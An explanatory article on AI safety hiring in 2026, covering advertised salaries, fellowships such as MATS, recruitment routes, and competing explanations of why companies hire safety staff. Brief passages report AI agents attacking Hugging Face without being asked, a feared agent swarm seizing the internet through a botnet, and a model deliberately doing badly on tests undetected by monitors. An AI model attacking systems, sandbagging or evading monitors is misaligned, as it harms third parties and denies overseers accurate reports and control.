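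Most of these posts are open to people without a doctorate. The clearest exception is Anthropic's chemical weapons post, advertised as *Policy Manager*, which requires a PhD in chemistry, chemical engineering or a related field and five to eight years in defence against chemical weapons or explosives. Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* (2026) requires a PhD or equivalent practical experience, six years in machine learning and at least one published paper. Stated minimums are only a rough guide to who gets hired, because an applicant without a degree may be competing with people who have doctorates.

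### Advertised pay

The ranges below are advertised base salaries for jobs in the United States, not average earnings. Each date is when the employer posted the job or had it listed online.

| Role | Employer | Advertised pay | Date | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety researcher | OpenAI | $380,000–$500,000 | September 2026 | not mentioned |
| Biological safety research manager | Anthropic | $405,000–$485,000 | September 2026 | not required |
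| Frontier risk researcher | OpenAI | $295,000–$445,000 | August 2026 | PhD "or other degree" |
| Misalignment researcher | OpenAI | $295,000–$445,000 | June 2026 | optional |
| Biological safety scientist | Anthropic | $300,000–$405,000 | July 2026 | PhD or equivalent experience |
| Alignment science researcher | Anthropic | $315,000–$340,000 | January 2026 | not required |
| Cyber policy lead | Anthropic | $285,000–$330,000 | August 2026 | not required |
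| Threat modeler | OpenAI | $325,000 | July 2026 | not mentioned |
| Biosafety red teaming specialist | OpenAI | $158,400–$320,000 | June 2026 | not mentioned |
| Chemical weapons policy manager | Anthropic | $245,000–$285,000 | April 2026 | required |
| Alignment research engineer | Google DeepMind | $174,000–$253,000 | August 2026 | not required |

Most of these employees also receive shares, which can be worth more than their salary, so comparisons of pay between companies are unreliable. Google DeepMind adds a target bonus of 15% and shares in Alphabet to a salary range that looks low. Staff can sell Alphabet shares on the stock market, while shares in a private company are harder to sell.

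OpenAI's agent safety post is the best-paid researcher post in the table, though OpenAI does not ask for a safety background. The only post that requires a doctorate is near the bottom. People who can train the largest models are probably harder for OpenAI to recruit than people who know the safety literature. But the agent safety post is also one of the newest in the table, so part of the difference may be due to a general rise in pay over the summer.

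These salaries are high even for the industry. Fast AI Jobs, the website that reposted Anthropic's advertisement for a biological safety scientist, gives a median of $216,750 across 122 AI research scientist posts with published pay. The difference has more to do with Anthropic than with safety work, because the website covers many smaller employers. A fair test would compare the pay of safety researchers with that of equally senior colleagues who build models at the same company, but the advertised ranges are too wide for that.

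### OpenAI's search for a Head of Preparedness

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In July 2024 the company moved him to a job on AI reasoning. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, describes safety as a related part of that job. Two OpenAI executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, took over the Preparedness team. Weng left OpenAI in November 2024, and by July 2025 Quiñonero Candela had become the company's head of recruiting.

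OpenAI appears to have named no successor for the rest of that year. The team continued its work without one, and in July 2025 the company treated a product as "high" risk in biology for the first time. But three people had led the work and moved on in under two years, while the company's models improved a great deal.

OpenAI published the job listing *Head of Preparedness* (2025) on 18 December. Nine days later Sam Altman drew attention to it on X, warning that the job would be stressful and that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". He mentioned three problems: how to give advanced hacking tools to defenders without helping attackers, how to release biological abilities, and how to become confident that systems that can improve themselves are safe.

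OpenAI offered a base salary of $555,000 plus shares. The head would be directly responsible for the whole process, from threat models through tests to protections, and for making sure that test results informed release decisions. The company wanted someone with deep technical expertise and experience of designing rigorous tests, who was comfortable making high-stakes technical judgements under uncertainty. Candidates also had to have led technical teams or projects and be able to deliver good work on tight timelines. OpenAI did not mention a degree, and it treated specialist knowledge of biology or cybersecurity as a bonus. The new head would have a small team and would depend on colleagues elsewhere in the company to act on its findings.

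On 3 February 2026, less than seven weeks after the advertisement, Altman announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro. Tang (2026) reports in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* that Scandinaro had been on an AI safety team at Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and planned to work with him on changes across the company. Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was not much time.

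The salary made headlines, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI had put safety above its other work. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, reports that some AI companies offer leading researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Where OpenAI found its candidate is more telling, because the head of a programme like this needs to know how a frontier developer tests and releases models, and people can learn that at only a handful of companies.

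### Fellowships and mentored research

Newcomers rarely start with a job at one of these companies. A common route begins with a course or private study and a small project that others can read. The newcomer then wins a fellowship, writes a paper with an experienced mentor, and applies for jobs with the paper and the mentor's recommendation. Many people hear of this route from 80,000 Hours, which also runs a job board that includes safety posts at the large developers. The board saves applicants from searching dozens of careers pages, but its staff choose which jobs to list, so it is a poor basis for counting them.

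MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, is among the best-known fellowships. Its summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London. Fellows received a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing and meals, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. Mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, government institutes and external evaluators, so a fellow can meet several possible employers.

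About 2,200 people applied to MATS for that summer and entered a three-stage selection process, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026). MATS places around 120 fellows in each round (*How many applicants made it to each stage?*). That is roughly one place for every 18 applicants, or about 5%, though MATS does not publish this as an official acceptance rate.

MATS reports that 80% of the fellows who finished before 2025 now work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have helped found AI safety start-ups that are still in business. These figures exclude fellows who finished later, when more people were looking for the same jobs, and they include work at nonprofits and in government as well as at technology companies. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a 2025 survey of former fellows, but its 123 replies came disproportionately from people who had done well or stayed in touch.

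The Anthropic Fellows Program leads more directly to one employer. It started in December 2024 with plans for 10 to 15 people, and now runs several four-month rounds a year. According to Rumage, Anthropic reads the application, checks references, gives technical tests and interviews, and finishes with a discussion about research. Fellows earn $3,850 a week and get about $15,000 a month for computing. Each fellow picks a project proposed by Anthropic's researchers and usually aims to publish a paper.

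Anthropic tells applicants to its fellowship that they don't need a doctorate, published papers or earlier work in machine learning. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship. Some of that work has gone into Anthropic's products. One fellow developed a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, and the company made it a key part of its ASL-3 protections.

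Over 35% of the fellows from past rounds later joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety. If that rate held for all 200 fellows, about 70 people would join in under two years, a large intake for a specialised field. The fellowship may not have got them their jobs, because Anthropic picks people who would have been strong candidates anyway. The company also benefits, because it can watch someone do research for four months before making an offer. The stipend is equivalent to about $200,000 a year, well below the salaries in Anthropic's researcher advertisements.

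Anthropic has not published an acceptance rate for the fellowship. It has widened the programme beyond safety, with separate tracks for machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so not all of the growth in fellows is in safety research.

OpenAI (2026) announced its own Safety Fellowship in April, as a trial programme for outside researchers. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, so there are no employment results yet. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that fellows receive a stipend, computing resources and mentors, and must produce a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). OpenAI posted the news hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. OpenAI may have timed the announcement to answer that report, but it had almost certainly designed the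 programme before the report appeared.

### Hiring people who already have the experience

Senior staff tend to arrive by other routes, and some come from universities. Madry came to OpenAI from MIT, and Samuel Bowman, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, came from New York University. Professors know how to run a research group, and companies give them access to models and computing power that few universities can afford.

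Companies also recruit from government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, though not in a safety research job. Axios describes talent as flocking to private companies instead of government. People also leave the companies. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Beth Barnes left OpenAI and later founded the evaluator METR. Both bodies now test models made by the companies whose former staff they employ. They could hardly do this work without such people, but they lose out when a company with far more money hires their best testers.

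The developers also hire from each other, and OpenAI loses staff this way as well as gaining them. Anthropic hired Jan Leike in May 2024, days after he resigned as joint leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team. In January 2026, a few weeks before Scandinaro went to OpenAI, Anthropic hired Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in emotional distress. Moves like these can spread good methods between companies, but they don't increase the total number of people doing the work.

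A company can also move its existing staff into this work. During 2026 Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Transfers are quicker than hiring because the engineers already know the company's systems. They also take people away from new products, so the company gives up more than it does by advertising a job. But only part of Anthropic's move concerns catastrophic risk, mainly the security work that makes models harder to steal. Reliability largely means keeping the service running, and privacy means protecting customers' data. A company can also reverse transfers just as quickly. For example, two leaders of OpenAI's Preparedness team moved to other jobs in the company during the team's first two years.

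### Who is missing

Recent graduates are the group most obviously left out, since employers ask for at least two years' experience in many of the advertisements above, and for eight in one. Education seems to be less of a barrier, at least to entering the field. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 40% of the former fellows had a bachelor's degree when they took part, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate. These fellows were on a training programme, though, and company staff may well have more degrees.

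Location also excludes people, because nearly all the posts in the table are in or near San Francisco, New York or Washington. Anthropic's fellows must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. Anthropic sponsors visas for employees, but not for every job. As a result, most users worldwide have few people from their own country among those who decide what counts as a safe answer.

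None of the jobs in the table calls for training in psychology or sociology, even though many harms depend on how people react to a chatbot. The companies do employ people with such training to work on child safety and mental health, so the gap may be limited to work on catastrophic risk.

Much less is known about sex and ethnicity. None of the three companies appears to publish these figures for its safety staff. LinkedIn's figures from August 2026 cover AI jobs in general and are not a reliable guide to safety teams, which draw on biology, security and government as well as computing.

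### A shortage of people, or of posts?

MATS calls the reduction of AI risk one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges, though it has an interest in the claim because it raises money to train people. Its summer programme had more than 2,000 applicants, but this is weak evidence against a shortage, because some were probably unqualified and many must have applied to several programmes at once.

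The companies' hiring suggests a shortage of experienced people. OpenAI offers up to $500,000 to researchers with no safety background, which it would not do if it could easily find enough researchers who had one. It hired its Head of Preparedness from a direct rival. Few virologists can program and also know the law on dangerous pathogens, so they are hard to find even at high salaries, and a four-month fellowship is too short to train one.

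Beginners face the opposite problem, partly because somebody has to supervise them. MATS has about 100 mentors for its 120 fellows, and most of the mentors have demanding jobs elsewhere. A company that takes on ten beginners may lose a good deal of its senior researchers' time, which is already scarce. AI agents could make this worse. If an agent can run a well-defined experiment for about $4 an hour, as in the trial by Chen and colleagues, companies have less reason to pay a beginner to do it, and beginners have fewer chances to learn.

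More money would not quickly turn the surplus of applicants into senior staff. Meanwhile, companies competing for the same experienced people can increase the number of job advertisements faster than the number of people employed. If OpenAI fills a new post by hiring someone from Anthropic, Anthropic may have to advertise for a replacement, in which case one new job produces two vacancies.

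## Three explanations of why companies are hiring

Poaching can increase the number of vacancies, but executives still have to approve a budget for each one, and commentators disagree about why they do. Some think the executives fear a catastrophe. Others think any company with such a powerful product would need these staff, whatever its executives believe about extinction. Sceptics think companies hire them mainly to reassure the public and regulators while development continues.

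### Fear of catastrophe

The fullest version of this case comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive published in September, and from its November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). As a series of premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems could soon do catastrophic damage, through misuse or because people lose control of them.
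2. Many companies and countries can build such systems, so if one careful company gave up, others would carry on.
3. The size of the danger is not fixed. It depends on how developers train, test and protect their models.
4. A careful company among the leaders makes the others more careful.
5. Being careful takes skilled people, so the company hires them.

Amodei supports the first premise with two recent developments. He thinks AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it now helps to build its successors. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his January essay, in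 which he already described the world as "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

The other two leading executives have said less. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Sam Altman wrote, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that he also promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support too, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. IBTimes UK reports that in May, Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that humanity was at "the foothills of the singularity". The singularity is the point at which AI starts to improve faster than people can follow, and his remark could express excitement as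 easily as fear. On these statements alone, the evidence of fear is much stronger for Amodei than for Altman or Hassabis.

Amodei calls the process in the fourth premise a "race to the top". Rivals can copy safety methods once a company publishes them, and published risk analyses help outsiders supervise the industry. Amodei also writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company may hire safety staff because its engineers want to work somewhere careful, even if its executives are not afraid.

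Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, suspects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that some of these candidates are just saying what Anthropic wants to hear, because it hires for cultural fit. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

Amodei also has an explanation for the timing. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or significantly deceive anybody. Studying them for misalignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can do both, so alignment researchers have far more to investigate. If he is right, demand for these researchers should rise with the models' abilities, even if executives are no more worried than before.

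The obvious objection is that the same leaders keep building AI. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which is close to the development that now worries Amodei most. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the share prospectus of Amodei's company, Anthropic, as describing a similar plan. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei warns about and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

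Amodei concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, even though it can also do more to raise the others' standards. But he argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

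Mowshowitz is not persuaded, because he thinks Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to compete on safety, and he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also notes that Amodei admits in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, the strategy gives Anthropic less reason to be first.

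That is a serious problem for the strategy, but a smaller one for the explanation of hiring. Amodei could hire people because of the second, third and fourth premises even if they were false, as long as he believed them. Continued building doesn't show whether he does, because someone who believed every premise and someone who only wanted the money would both build, though they would behave differently when safety became expensive.

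### Business and legal need

Makers of aircraft, medicines and lifts all employ safety staff, and nobody takes this as a sign that their executives expect the end of the world. The same reasoning applies to AI:

1. Customers pay for AI systems and give them access to their code, accounts and private data.
2. When a system fails, the seller can lose customers, face lawsuits or fines, and find insurance harder to get.
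3. Preventing failures, and proving afterwards that the company tried, takes people to test, monitor and keep records.
4. More customers and more capable products mean more of this work.
5. A profitable AI company would therefore hire safety staff even if everyone in charge thought extinction was nonsense.

Many of the jobs in news reports fit this account well. InternetUA attributes the demand partly to the need to make systems comply with regulations and companies' internal rules. One of its examples is a programme manager job at Meta, paying up to $209,000 a year, on a team that deals with governance, risk and compliance. The other figures LinkedIn released with its 91% also suggest an industry that is installing a great deal of AI. Segye Ilbo reports that demand for specialists who set up AI on customers' premises rose 226% in a year, and demand for AI forensic analysts, who recover digital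 evidence, rose 169%. New job categories can grow very fast from almost nothing, so these percentages are a poor guide to how many people companies want. But they show safety jobs growing alongside jobs that exist purely to get AI into use.

The law can turn this need into a budget. Amodei himself argues, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that an AI company should have to answer for damage it does through a lack of "reasonable care". American courts have a rough formula for reasonable care, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 in a case about a barge. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

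cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm.

Suppose a team of 20 costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The team saves an average of $20 million a year, so it is worth hiring on financial grounds alone. If the company didn't hire the team and the accident happened, the victims' lawyers could use the same calculation against the company.

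The formula also implies that a company that followed only its financial interest would spend too little on preventing the very worst outcomes, though it might spend enough on ordinary ones. Shareholders cannot lose more than their company is worth. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so if one of its models did $10 trillion of damage, the shareholders would bear at most 8.5% of it. If a model caused human extinction, nobody would be alive to sue. Mowshowitz calls liability a vital tool but doubts that it is enough, because "the incentives do not line up".

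Investors, like courts, give companies a reason to hire safety staff. IBTimes UK calls OpenAI's safety research a financial priority because large investors and regulators are examining how AI companies manage risk. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and was preparing to sell shares, so it needed those investors. It is unclear what they want from the company's safety tests. They will want the tests to work if they inspect them, but may otherwise be satisfied that the tests exist.

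The main problem with this explanation is timing. OpenAI and DeepMind had safety researchers around 2016, when OpenAI had nothing to sell and there were no laws on frontier AI. OpenAI released its first commercial product in 2020, and the European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and did not release Claude to the public until 2023. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in 2025, Amodei said he and his co-founders had left OpenAI because they felt its leaders were not taking these issues seriously. He cited Anthropic's very early investment in interpretability as evidence of their own commitment.

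The business explanation is only slightly weaker if it doesn't cover the early years. The first teams were tiny, and LinkedIn's figure is about growth in 2025 and 2026, when the companies had many customers and new laws to comply with. A start-up can also hire for the customers it hopes to have. It is harder to show that hiring followed customers rather than the models' abilities, since customer numbers and abilities grew quickly at the same time.

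Jobs that deal with weapons don't help much to show whether companies are hiring out of fear or for business reasons. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) describes analysts who work to stop the company's AI from helping anyone build a weapon. The company may want these analysts because it fears a catastrophe. It would also have a business reason to hire them, since a company whose product helped to kill thousands of people would probably not survive the lawsuits.

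Research on loss of control used to be a clearer test of why companies were hiring, because hardly any customer had a reason to pay for it. The attack on Hugging Face made the test less clear. An agent that attacks strangers' computers is a faulty product as well as a warning about future systems, and a bank deciding whether to give agents access to its accounts will want to know that the developer has fixed the problem.

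### Reassurance

The most cynical explanation is that companies hire safety staff for the impression they make:

1. AI companies need the public to tolerate them, governments to leave them mostly alone, and investors to keep paying.
2. A visible safety staff suggests that competent people have the danger in hand, so nobody else has to step in.
3. Outsiders can see staff, papers and promises much more easily than they can see whether the danger has fallen.
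4. A company can therefore get most of the benefit from work that reduces danger very little, and it benefits twice if the work also improves the product.

IT Brew's *AI threats and risk are changing how we see the technology* describes the situation in the first premise, with low public trust in the industry and politicians moving to restrain it. It also quotes Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, who sees corporate calls for a slower pace and outside checks mostly as a way to shed responsibility. She says recent incidents suggest that basic measures such as access control are "an afterthought to many people building the technology".

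People often confuse this argument with the claim that warnings of extinction are advertising. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, Richard Seymour argues that insiders who say their product could wipe out humanity are really saying that it is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Serazio (2026) takes a similar view in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, published in the business magazine Fortune. The news site Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay could also be read as "a positioning statement".

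But warnings alarm people, and reassurance is supposed to calm them. The arguments are consistent only if the company is claiming both that its product is powerful enough to be dangerous and that its own people are the right ones to manage the danger. The company would then hire safety staff to make the second claim believable.

#### What the safetywashing paper measured

The best evidence for the third and fourth premises comes from people who take catastrophic risk very seriously. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) came mostly from researchers at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction. It examines whether common safety tests measure anything other than how capable a model is. If they don't, a company can train a bigger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety.

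Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 results on which the models differed most. This combination, which they used as a capability score, accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, with a higher rank on a safety test always meaning safer, and measured how well the capability and safety rankings agreed.

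The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. If no two models tie, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n),

where n is the number of models. With five models in the same order except for two neighbours who have swapped places, the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9, or 90%. A result near 100% means that the safety test puts the models in almost the same order as a test of ability would. A negative result means the more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

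| Safety test | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | questions on long texts, for research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
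| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The first four safety tests in the table correlated with general ability at least as strongly as the ability tests correlated with one another, which was 67.5% on average. MT-Bench also had a correlation of 79.8% with the computing power used in training, so a developer could expect a better score just from using more computing power.

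The lower half of the table is good news for safety researchers. The bias tests measured something other than ability, and more capable models were more sycophantic, so nobody could pass off a bigger model as progress on sycophancy. Ren and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at knowing what is right but may not be more likely to do it. They warn against relying on this rule without measuring, because they found it hard to predict which tests would be independent of ability.

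The paper partly supports the reassurance explanation by showing that companies could present better capabilities as better safety. For example, Google DeepMind had reported higher scores on a version of a bias test that had a 76.8% correlation with capability, although the test's creators had included that version only for comparison. But Ren and colleagues accept that this confusion can be unintentional, and they studied tests, not the work of safety staff. A high correlation also doesn't make a problem unimportant, because users are still better off if bigger models repeat fewer falsehoods.

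Comparing a model with itself avoids much of the difficulty. Chen and colleagues scored their AI agents' work this way, so the gains could not have come from using a bigger model. One fault they studied was sycophancy, which Ren and colleagues had found to be worse in more capable models. At least some recent safety work is therefore hard to dismiss as capability work relabeled as safety.

#### Safety work that sells

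Safety research can also make money directly, as training on human judgements did for ChatGPT. Ren and colleagues include an argument of this kind among the intuitive arguments they distrust. According to this argument, "human preferences" in practice means the preferences of people who want code completed and documents summarised, so alignment becomes "business alignment". Ren and colleagues don't present this as a finding, but their result for MT-Bench fits it.

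If a company mostly funds safety work that helps sales, it will neglect work that makes a model slower, more expensive or less willing to answer, such as strict biology filters. Anthropic has loosened its biology filters, but if they are as robust as before, as the company says, the change doesn't show that it put sales ahead of safety.

#### Attention and present harms

Critics who worry more about present harms still complain, as Gebru and her colleagues did in 2023, that talk of a hypothetical future draws attention away from those harms. Some add that such talk makes the people who build AI the natural experts on its dangers. Seymour makes the same argument about attention in Jacobin, and Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks the constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from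 AI* argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how the news decides who counts as an expert. Insiders get a credulous hearing whether they are hopeful or terrified, while outside critics are ignored or treated as token sceptics.

The complaint about expertise is stronger than the claim about attention. An engineer who trains language models has no special knowledge of how a society would cope with a crisis, and companies gain influence when everyone assumes otherwise. Public attention to AI, however, can grow, and a frightened legislator may support rules that also cover everyday harms. Companies also still hire people to work on child safety and fraud. They might have spent more on this work if nobody had mentioned extinction, but that is hard to find out.

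#### Would reassurance look like this?

Some of the companies' disclosures are hard to explain as attempts to reassure people. Anthropic raised its own estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk in a system card, and OpenAI reported that its model could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors noticing. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that if employees' public warnings are marketing, they are "a massive failure", because they have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as the companies need fast growth to justify their share sales. It also argues that many people in Silicon Valley earnestly believe AI could harm humanity.

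Supporters of the reassurance explanation have two replies. The first is that safety research is not very costly for companies of this size. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A hypothetical team of 500 researchers at $1 million each would cost $500 million a year, less than 1% of annual revenue at that rate. Computing power is scarcer, so the share of it that goes to safety work is a better sign of how much a company is willing to give up. The second reply is that a system card that admits some faults is more reassuring than one with no bad news, because people trust the rest of it more.

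These replies leave a mild version of the explanation plausible. In that version, sincere researchers do real work, executives are glad of the good impression it makes, and the work would lose out if it ever got in the way of a major release, all without anyone lying. It is much harder to believe that executives invented the danger, hired hundreds of people to study it, and then published results that hurt them.

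### Why all three can be partly true

One job can have several causes. When a company hires an analyst to watch for attempts to get help with nuclear weapons, the founder may want the post because she fears an attack, the lawyer because he fears a lawsuit, and the policy team because it looks good to a Senate committee. Different jobs can also have different causes. Business need is probably enough to explain most compliance posts, but it explains interpretability research in 2021 less well.

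The percentages of hiring due to each motive therefore don't have to add up to 100. Suppose a company has 100 safety posts. Fifty make sense only for business reasons, 20 only because of fear, and 30 for either reason. If the fear disappeared, the company would cut 20 posts, but fear alone would have been enough to create 50. Either number is a fair answer to how much of the hiring is due to fear. The 30 posts that either motive would produce don't help to tell the motives apart, and advertising more posts like them wouldn't help either.

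### Where the explanations part

The explanations lead to different expectations about the jobs, their resources, what prompted the hiring, and the staff's authority and beliefs.

| | Fear of catastrophe | Business and legal need | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which jobs grow fastest | alignment, interpretability, tests for weapons and loss of control | trust and safety, security, compliance | policy posts and research that outsiders notice |
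| Share of staff and computing power | rises as models become more capable | keeps pace with customers and legal duties | stays small, especially for computing power |
| What sets off hiring | test results and near misses, even if they never become public | contracts, laws, lawsuits and costly accidents | bad press, hearings and share sales |
| Whether staff can stop a model | yes, even at great cost to the company | yes, if a release would cost more than a delay | they can advise, but leaders overrule them when it matters |
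| What staff believe | most fear a catastrophe and think their work makes one less likely | views vary, and many rarely think about extinction | many are sincere, but doubt that leaders listen |

Timing is a poor test for hiring in the second half of 2026, because the attack on Hugging Face was a sign of danger, a legal problem and bad publicity, so all three explanations predict more hiring after it. Timing is more useful when hiring followed a worrying result inside a company before anyone outside knew about it, or a new law that took effect when nothing had gone wrong.

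The mix of jobs is a better guide to why companies are hiring, provided one looks at duties and not just titles. A sharp rise in compliance jobs would be consistent with the view that leaders are afraid, since companies have to obey the law whether or not their leaders are afraid. But if jobs in alignment and loss-of-control research barely grew while all other safety jobs doubled, it would be hard to argue that fear caused the growth.

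The authority of safety staff is probably the hardest thing for a company to fake, because the company has to give something up when they stop a model. A delay is weak evidence of that authority if the product wasn't ready or a customer had already complained. It is stronger evidence if the company had a finished model, waiting buyers and no legal obstacle, and held the model back on its safety staff's advice.

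Marcus thinks the prediction of extinction by 2030 is absurd, but he values the public warning that Jacob Coxon gave when he resigned from Anthropic in September as a sign of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking. Sincere fear among researchers is weak evidence about why their employer pays them, however, because a company that wanted only to reassure the public would also do well to hire believers, who are more convincing than cynics. What researchers report about their work is more useful, since someone who runs dangerous-capability evaluations will usually know whether anybody acted on the last bad result.

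## How many jobs there are and how many concern catastrophe

LinkedIn's 91% figure covers every kind of AI safety job, so it cannot show whether alignment and loss-of-control research are a growing share of the total, as the fear explanation predicts. Daniel Shapero, LinkedIn's chief executive, announced the figure at Talent Connect, the company's recruitment conference. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reported it on 30 September, a day before the date Segye Ilbo gives.

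### What LinkedIn counted

Accounts of the 91% differ on what rose. Exame and InternetUA describe more vacancies, while Segye Ilbo describes more hiring demand. These may be two translations of the same measure, but LinkedIn does use more than one measure of job growth. Its annual list of fast-growing American jobs relies on the job changes that members record on their profiles, according to Social Media Today's *LinkedIn Shares Data on Rising Job Roles*, so it reflects jobs that people have started rather than vacancies that employers want to fill.

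None of these accounts states how many job postings LinkedIn started from, which job titles and countries it included, or how it treated advertisements that employers posted twice. LinkedIn does publish such counts for larger categories. CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says* reports that LinkedIn counted 639,000 new AI-related postings in the United States between 2023 and 2025, of which 75,000 were for AI engineers. A similar count for AI safety would make the 91% figure far more useful.

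The definition matters just as much, because employers have been splitting safety work into specialised jobs with titles such as "safeguards analyst" or "threat modeler". If LinkedIn searches for particular titles, its count could change when companies rename existing jobs.

Two other growth rates put the 91% in context. *LinkedIn members with AI literacy skills 78% more likely to be hired* (Rijo, 2026) gives one for jobs that require AI literacy, and a LinkedIn press release from August 2026 gives one for American AI jobs as a whole.

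| Type of job | Rise | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-deployed AI experts, who set up AI at a customer's premises | 226% | one year |
| AI forensic analysts | 169% | one year |
| AI safety | 91% | one year |
| Jobs that require AI literacy | about 65% | per year |
| All AI jobs in the United States | about 100% | since 2023 |

A doubling over three years is about 26% a year, so AI safety seems to be growing faster than AI jobs in general but more slowly than installing AI for customers, which more than tripled. These growth rates fit the business explanation slightly better than the others, but nobody outside LinkedIn knows how small the three categories were at the start.

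LinkedIn's 2026 list of the ten fastest-growing American jobs includes AI engineers, AI consultants and data annotators, but no AI safety jobs. The list used data from 2023 to 2025, so the rise in safety hiring may have come later. There may also have been too few safety jobs for LinkedIn to rank.

The contrast with the wider job market is real but easy to overstate. In January 2026, *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data* (Shapero, 2026) put global hiring 20% below its pre-pandemic level. By the autumn, LinkedIn's estimate of new jobs due to AI had reached nearly 2 million. Safety hiring was therefore growing in a part of the economy that was already expanding, so comparing it with flat overall hiring makes its growth look more unusual than it was.

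### Mostly everyday harms in the examples

InternetUA illustrates the 91% with four jobs. Three of them, the child-safety, family-policy and compliance posts at Anthropic, Google and Meta, have no obvious connection with catastrophe.

The fourth job, a data scientist on OpenAI's safety staff, is harder to classify. OpenAI lists trust and safety, fraud, security, alignment research and biosecurity among the helpful backgrounds. The person hired could spend the year measuring payment fraud or how often people ask for help with a virus, and LinkedIn would count one AI safety post in either case.

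Exame also gives everyday examples of the work: checking whether a chatbot gives away confidential information, produces unsuitable content or obeys malicious commands. Segye Ilbo illustrates the same 91% with alignment jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, which would give readers a very different idea of what had grown. Journalists chose the examples in both articles, so neither set is a fair sample.

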